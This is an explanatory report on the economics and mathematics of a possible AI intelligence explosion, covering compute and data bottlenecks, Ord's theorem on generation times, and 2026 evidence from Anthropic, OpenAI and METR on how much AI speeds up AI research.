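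Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformers' efficiency advantage grew with scale. Transformers were about 8 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data brought another 3.7-fold gain, which also grew with scale. Improvements that help equally at every size contributed only a 2.6-fold gain.

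These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. At very small compute budgets, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient over the same years.

These results support the concern that some of the progress attributed to research in estimates of r came from more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers, which requires no new discoveries after the first transformer, can appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

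Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme case. Economists usually assume that an AI's capability, here written C, is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, T. Suppose instead that:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, whereas the usual formula would give 100,000. Capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. Once capability stops rising, the AI researchers stop improving too, and the loop loses the gains that were meant to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000 because more of the algorithmic progress becomes usable.

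Cunningham and colleagues also give a reply. Companies may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were expanding their compute. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply, and they could not have tested methods that needed far more chips than they owned. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would have different incentives, and might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

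This reply is reasonable but untested. Many researchers have always worked with small budgets, so they had an incentive to find methods that work well in small training runs. Yet the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not produce large gains at small scale. However, large developers adopted most of those innovations, so the list could be missing methods designed for small training runs.

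A simpler reason why frozen compute need not end progress is that it may be frozen at a high level. Someone with the chips of 2023 and the algorithms of 2012 could have made the whole 3,360-fold gain without buying more hardware, provided they found the right algorithms. They would have missed only the further gains from using those algorithms at still larger scale. In the toy case, progress likewise continues until A catches up with T, and nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to that point.

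The study has limits. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations far beyond anything the researchers trained. More careful tuning might have made the LSTMs perform better. The study ends in 2023 and does not cover training by trial and error, which has since become important. It gives good evidence that part of the historical growth in efficiency would disappear if compute stopped growing, but it cannot show how large that part would be today.

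### When the data run out

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills that no human has. A system that learned only by imitating people would have few suitable examples once it had surpassed them.

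How serious a data shortage would be depends on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages. They expect developers to gain from filtering only once. They also cite the opposite argument from Ho and colleagues, that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious. In a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although one newer dataset was said to be ten times better.

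In mathematics and programming, a model can get around the limit. It can attempt a problem many times while a program checks each answer, and then train on the attempts that succeeded. The developer needs problems and a reliable way to check answers, but no person has to supply the solutions. A model can therefore learn to solve problems that none of its makers could, and compute replaces many of the human examples that training needed before.

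Parts of AI research are easy to check in this way. If an AI proposes a faster training method, the developer can run it and measure the time it takes and the quality of the result. Subjects that rely on slow observations of the world can't be checked as quickly. The loop might therefore produce a system that is superhuman at AI research but not a superintelligence, because it keeps improving the narrow capabilities useful for making better algorithms while a lack of data holds back the broad capabilities that other work requires.

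Using checks to avoid the data limit makes the compute limit more important, because each test of a training method uses experimental compute. Some research decisions are also hard to check even with ample resources. It may take months of further work to find out whether a new direction was worth pursuing, which leaves an AI with few examples to learn from.

### More chips from better AI

In practice, compute need not stay fixed. AI could design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them.

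In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analyse such connections as a network, in which progress in one field helps progress in others. Cunningham and colleagues set out their condition for acceleration, which starts with a table of elasticities. Each elasticity is the percentage by which progress in one field speeds up when the technology in another improves by 1 per cent. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the feedback. It is roughly the factor by which the effect of a small improvement eventually grows or shrinks each time it passes round the network. Progress accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

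In an invented example with two fields, a 1 per cent improvement in software increases yearly software progress by 0.8 per cent and yearly chip progress by 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in chips increases chip progress by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.3 per cent. Neither field would accelerate alone, because a 1 per cent improvement in either increases its own yearly progress by less than 1 per cent. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.3.

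Two such fields accelerate together if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Here the effects multiply to 0.09 and the shortfalls to 0.06, so progress accelerates, with an eigenvalue of about 1.05. If each field's effect on the other were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the product would be 0.04 and progress would slow down. So a software loop too weak to sustain itself can still be part of a larger loop that can.

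The same reasoning applies when some tasks remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and his co-authors that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. This agrees with Tadepalli's result that how fast automation happens can matter more than whether it is completed. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow progress.

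Money creates further loops, because more capable AI raises the income of its owner or of the whole economy, and some of that income pays for compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues add up three channels, whose combined strength has to exceed 1. The first is the familiar one, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. In the second, income from AI pays for the chips and data used to train the next model, which could in theory cause acceleration even if nobody improved an algorithm. In the third, income pays for chips that run both experiments and AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms.

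Revenue already helps individual AI companies pay for more compute. The evidence for such a loop in the economy as a whole is much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies also fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. The loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn, and changes in those expectations could strengthen or break it before the earnings arrive.

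More chips do not necessarily relieve a shortage of large experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments version, the ratio of research compute to training compute limits how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. A company that doubles both can train a model with twice the compute, but it can run no more experiments near that model's size than it could near the old one's. To run more, it would have to use the new chips for research and let its largest models grow more slowly.

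Spending on compute also cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. Power supplies and local opposition may limit it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Loops through hardware are also much slower than loops through software. A developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it is ready, but a better chip design helps only after manufacturers have produced the chips and builders have finished the data centres, which Chan and colleagues say typically takes years. Software and hardware research could therefore together meet the condition for acceleration but complete only a few rounds in a decade.

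## How fast could progress become, and where would it level off?

Even a loop that runs entirely through software needs time to complete each round, and this limits how fast progress can become. Suppose AI systems design faster computers and also run on them. Doubling the speed of computers takes them two years the first time. They then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. All the doublings together take:

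2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast.

Ord gives this as a simplified version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He also assumed that people would keep buying more artificial computer scientists. If a year's budget could buy one, at the starting price, for every ten human computer scientists, their number became infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations would stop being valid before then, but he still thought research capacity could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

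Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and install new machines. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

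Ord uses "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics, for the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. He argues that this time largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

### The delay that smooth equations hide

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous. Progress at each moment depends on capability at that moment, so every small gain immediately speeds up research. In practice, researchers have to test an idea, and often train a new model, before any gain can help with further research.

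Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough that a smooth equation describes the sound well enough, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

A delay before gains take effect can greatly change how fast AI capability grows. Suppose a measure of capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If every gain takes effect at once, A becomes infinite after one year. If gains take effect only at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after five years. If they take effect at the end of each month, A is only about 7 after one year, but nearly 6 million six months later.

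If each step takes a fixed amount of time, A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. But monthly steps postpone the most extreme growth by only about half a year, which would be little reassurance to people living through it.

Real generations overlap because developers can continue their research while the next model trains, but this does not remove the delay. Ord also considers smooth equations in which progress today depends on capability one generation earlier. If that delay is fixed, these equations can't produce infinite growth either.

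### Two conditions for infinite growth

Growth is "singular" if capability passes every finite level before some finite date. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without bound.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains of all generations add up to a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many generations.

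Growth can fail the condition on time even when generations keep getting shorter. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths approach zero, but the total time grows without limit, passing ten years after about 12,000 generations. Ord combines these times with a rule that each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, and the growth still isn't singular. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits in just over two years.

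The condition on gains fails if successive generations take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, while the gains are 10 points, 5, 2.5 and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years, but capability rises by only 20 points in total.

Singular growth can also be slow. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n points. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the gains add up without limit while the times add up to about a century, so capability becomes infinite after about a century. Halfway through that century, it has risen by only about 69 points. A process that doubled capability every year would be far ahead by then, even though its capability would never become infinite. We therefore can't predict much about how fast growth will be over the next few decades from whether it is singular.

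Doubling times can't replace generation times in Ord's theorem. If each monthly generation multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time remains a month.

### Between exponential and infinite

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in the first year and keeps speeding up, but it is still finite on every date.

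Most recent models of AI progress cannot produce this kind of growth because they make the rate of progress proportional to capability raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power gives singular growth.

The roboticist Hans Moravec explored the boundary between exponential and singular growth in two short notes. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that knowledge makes computers faster. Growth is exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but singular, reaching infinity in a finite time, if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. The second result surprised Moravec, who had expected tamer growth from such a modest assumption.

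In the sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that any power above 1 produces a singularity. In his units, growth becomes infinite at time 1 if the power is 2, at time 10 if it is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01. When he instead made the percentage growth rate rise with the logarithm of capability, growth was extremely fast but there was no singularity. Squaring the logarithm brought the singularity back.

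Ord suggests that an equation with a logarithm might arise if each AI researcher's output rises slightly as the workforce grows, because researchers learn from one another's work. Total research then grows a little faster than the number of researchers. In a smooth equation, however, growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite depends on a delicate balance that even mild diminishing returns could upset. Ord's model with steps produces such growth without that balance, provided the percentage gains keep increasing and the generation time cannot fall to zero.

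### How short could a generation become?

Training a new model is probably the slowest major step in a software loop. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In a rough Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examined whether this delay would prevent acceleration.

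Davidson divides the loop into improving the software and training a new model. His central estimate is that once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. The loop's speed then doubles after every six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer. This assumes that developers can spread the smaller run across enough chips. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

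The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number needed to two. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, which leaves out training time, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Adding one more would increase the time to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

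Davidson also built a simple simulation of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all the research before developers have shortened their training runs. When the simulation begins, software is improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table shows how long capability takes to become infinite, a point he uses only to mark the end of the explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
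|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that if training runs still take about three months when full automation arrives, the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. It could finish sooner if runs were already much shorter, or if developers found large improvements that did not require retraining.

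Both of Davidson's calculations assume that delays can keep shrinking. In the first, the length of a training run has to halve every time the pace of progress doubles. The second, a simulation, has no minimum generation time because it trains one system continuously and lets every better algorithm take effect at once. If there were a minimum generation time, Ord's theorem would rule out infinite growth in both calculations.

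However, developers might run out of better algorithms before they reached that minimum. Davidson's central estimate is that shortening a 90-day run to 11 days takes 18 doublings of efficiency, an increase of about 260,000-fold. By then the pace of progress would have risen only eightfold.

Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. Developers can train a finished model further, connect it to better tools, or reduce the compute each answer takes. Davidson leaves these improvements out of his retraining simulation and says that large gains from them could allow much faster progress.

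Ord is more sceptical about very short loops. An AI might take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops therefore improve only a small part of the system, and a fast explosion would need large gains from loops that are now slow.

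Ord's paper appeared in August 2026 and has drawn little published response. A month later, Chan and colleagues described it in a note as a theoretical treatment of the time between rounds of research. They say there is no direct evidence of how much slow steps would hold back progress, and that nobody knows how much it could help to train models more efficiently or to improve finished models.

### From human pace to a plateau

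Ord thinks it quite plausible that each generation would multiply capability by a roughly constant factor while the generation time fell to some minimum. Progress would then pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.
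4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

For example, suppose each generation doubles capability and takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from a year. If there were no minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. With a minimum of one month, capability follows the same course for the first nine years and two months, rising about 17 million-fold, and then doubles once a month.

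An equation can therefore be accurate for years even if it eventually gives an impossible answer. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) noted that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. He quoted earlier researchers who treat a singularity in an equation as a sign that a "change of regime" is coming. In this example, the change comes when generations can't get any shorter.

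A low ceiling could end growth before the fast exponential phase begins. If capability in the example can reach at most a million times the starting level, growth has to level off while generations are still getting shorter.

### Ceilings far below the ultimate limit

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion long before it produced a perfectly rational mind, which people sometimes assume would be its end point. Even a perfectly rational mind would still need experiments to learn about the world and could not reliably predict chaotic systems.

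Limited resources could cause progress to level off. A superintelligence that used the energy of a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one confined to the solar system, but spreading that far would take a very long time. Hardware could also limit progress, since even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Sandberg (2018) found that processing speeds were still far from their physical limits, although communication had already reached the physical speed limit. Faster processors could therefore help a great deal, but signals between distant machines would still take time.

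Algorithms could also limit progress. The best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than some entirely different system running on the same chips. An AI that kept improving neural networks could reach that limit without finding the better design.

AI might not be able to learn some skills from the available data, especially skills that people can't easily put into words. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* counters that AI could produce better data than any that people have produced, and that having to do so would slow an explosion but not stop it. This argument is most convincing for tasks where a program can check the answers.

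Finally, weaknesses in the starting system could limit all the systems that follow. Each new AI might also be more complicated and harder to improve, until the extra difficulty cancelled out the extra ability. Two intelligence explosions that started from different systems could therefore level off at different points, and neither would necessarily come close to the best possible AI.

A standard equation for levelling off shows why a ceiling can be hard to see in advance. If K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it, then:

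growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/K)

When A is 1 per cent of K, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling, but when A is half of K, it is half as fast. Nearly all the slowdown comes in the last few doublings, so years of steady exponential growth provide little evidence of where it will level off.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress meets computational and physical limits, but they say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes a distance to those limits in its growth model. An explosion could be small even with a high r if today's software is already close to its limit.

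### When infinity is only a perfect score

The apparent shape of growth can depend on the scale used to measure it. For example, when a chess program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale than exponential growth does. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. If one person measured a chess program by its rating and another measured it by its odds of winning, they could disagree about whether its progress was exponential, but they would agree about whether it was singular.

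The same progress might grow without limit on one scale but reach a maximum on another. Suppose an AI completes 90 per cent of some kind of task correctly, and this share rises by one percentage point a month. At first it fails once in every 10 tasks on average. It fails once in 20 after five months, once in 50 after eight, once in 100 after nine, and never after ten. The average number of tasks between failures has then grown without limit, although the success rate has only risen steadily from 90 to 100 per cent.

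Ord compares this to a problem in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates he used and that nothing at the horizon is infinite.

METR's time horizons behave somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could reliably complete tasks of any length, provided they were the kind METR tests. That system might still be bad at learning from experience or at having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less compute. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily shorten the generation time, and under Ord's theorem growth can be singular only if the generation time shortens.

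Algorithmic efficiency, another measure used to track the explosion, could also go to infinity while some human abilities remained out of reach. Unlimited efficiency would make it possible to run any number of AI researchers and train enormous models, but Ord doubts that today's methods would then succeed at everything, especially where no program can judge the quality of an answer.

### What early growth can reveal

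A few years of measurements cannot prove that growth will be singular, because whether generation times have a finite sum depends on all the generations that have not happened yet. In the example with the one-month minimum, nine years of perfect data would fit singular growth exactly, and only data from later generations would show that growth was not singular.

Early measurements can't rule out singular growth either. Progress may slow because one method is nearly exhausted, then accelerate when researchers find another. An estimate of r below 1 during the slow period would be accurate for that period but wrong about the future.

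Ord nevertheless considers such estimates limited evidence. Estimated returns high enough for acceleration should make an explosion seem more likely, and lower ones less likely. But near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect those differences.

These limits matter less for a shorter forecast, because an intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth. If ten more doublings would be enough to cause one, returns only need to stay high for that long, and recent measurements are a better guide to the next ten doublings than to the distant future. They still don't rule out an unexpected ceiling or a training step that can't be shortened further.

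Ord therefore suggests tracking how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Generation time would be fairly easy to monitor, because developers know how long their training runs take. He proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for initial training and for later training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

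## Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Until governments require the kind of reporting Ord proposes, outsiders have to judge the feedback loop from what AI companies choose to publish. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether the acceleration of AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Their rough answer was that it had not, but the feedback was getting stronger.

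### Once round the loop

Better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put a number on each of these steps and multiply them. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

returns to research effort × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

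The first factor is r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency has tripled every year. For research effort, they average the growth in staff and in compute, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff and compute have also each roughly tripled every year, so r comes out at 1.

The other two factors use the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many AI tests into this single score to compare models evaluated on different tests. Across past models, the index rose about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms, which the formula uses). Cunningham and colleagues assume that the same growth in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by just as much, so the third factor is 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore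 adds about 4.5 points.

Nobody has measured the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

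Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

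The product of the three factors is then about 0.59. If people improve the algorithms by 1 per cent, the more capable AI eventually adds another 0.59 per cent, that improvement adds a further 0.34 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. AI can therefore more than double the effect of human research without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

The result does not depend on the index's units. If Epoch doubled every gap between models on its scale, each point would add half as much research effort, but each gain in efficiency would add twice as many points.

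### How easily the verdict changes

In a short METR note about the paper, two of its nine authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason for caution is that Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models was 1.9 rather than 1. Some estimates of efficiency growth are also much higher than threefold a year. The table puts these alternatives into the same formula, a calculation the paper does not include. Where efficiency grows faster, the table keeps research effort tripling every year.

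| Assumption | r | Research effort needed per index point | Total rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 1.0 | 15 per cent | 12-fold |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 13 per cent | 8.7-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models | 1.9 | 8 per cent | 3.7-fold |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 3.2-fold |

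A fourfold rise in research effort would be enough in the last two rows but not in the first two. The conclusion can therefore reverse without any new evidence about how much AI helps researchers.

However, research effort has probably risen much less than fourfold. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point, which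 is too low for every row of the table.

The poll also measured staff productivity, while the formula uses total research effort, which includes experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If each input counts in proportion to its cost, as their method assumes, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or roughly 3 per cent per index point. The true effect could be larger if AI also helps companies learn more from each experiment, but it would have to be more than twice as large to reach even the lowest threshold.

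The best reason to expect a higher figure is that 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six, each of those six would have brought more than 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

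They also suggest estimating the missing factor by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by how much an extra index point adds to the value of each AI researcher's work. No company publishes the first number, and an older study puts the second at 15 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold, while at 15 per cent even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

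OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI labour increasingly valuable, but it also means that research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which lowers r. If running AI made up a tenth of research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year, while efficiency and everything else tripled, r would fall to about 0.76 and the threshold would rise from 15 to 20 per cent per point.

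The formula therefore gives modest support to the view that the loop was not self-sustaining by mid-2026. The loop falls short of the threshold on most plausible readings of the productivity figures, but it could exceed the threshold if r is high and AI's usefulness has recently jumped.

### What the companies count

Most of the figures that AI companies publish on AI R&D automation measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster research goes.

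In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code went into work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing long-neglected errors. The extra code also created a new bottleneck, because people still have to review it.

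In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

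Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

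Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if the tasks it leads rarely hold a project up.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more relevant to this question. One test requires the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would improve far less. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows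 rapid progress at improving code when someone else has set the goal.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes while still being a worse guide than a researcher who is choosing well.

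Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

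Evidence from OpenAI is similarly mixed. Chan and colleagues quote the company saying it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts" of its work, but they also report that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, concludes that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The report also finds it unclear how much AI is speeding up research, because developers do not report this systematically.

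### Two years of progress in one

The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from a review of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the background. Anthropic has set a threshold, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached it, then invited METR to examine that claim. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its AI, and interviewed the people who build the models.

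METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

On a simple reading, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic seems to have thought it was close too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that a few days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

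METR's main evidence included the scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three better than any it had released. Around October 2025, these scores began rising about twice as fast. 80,000 Hours says METR ruled out extra compute as the cause. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think any of these could explain why it lasted.

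This reasoning is difficult to check because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The company said the details might help its competitors. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Hyperdimensional mentions critics from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained of a lack of rigour or argued that Anthropic's progress reflects its spending on compute, which has grown even faster. The second objection contradicts METR's conclusion about compute, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the missing data.

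Even if METR is right, a doubled pace would not mean the acceleration is self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep increasing even with the same staff and hardware. METR found only one increase, and Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a product of only 0.5 would eventually double the effect of people and new chips. The finding also covers only tasks with clear goals, so it may reflect narrow capabilities more than broad ones.

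METR's result is still a reason to take the upper end of the earlier estimates more seriously. It suggests that AI's contribution rose sharply in late 2025, and an average over the 16 index points would partly hide such a rise.

### Agents against people on a small training problem

Outside the companies, METR (2026) has tested whether AI agents can improve a training method that people have worked on for years. The test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The problem resembles the early training of large models, and at least one method that began in the contest is now widely used.

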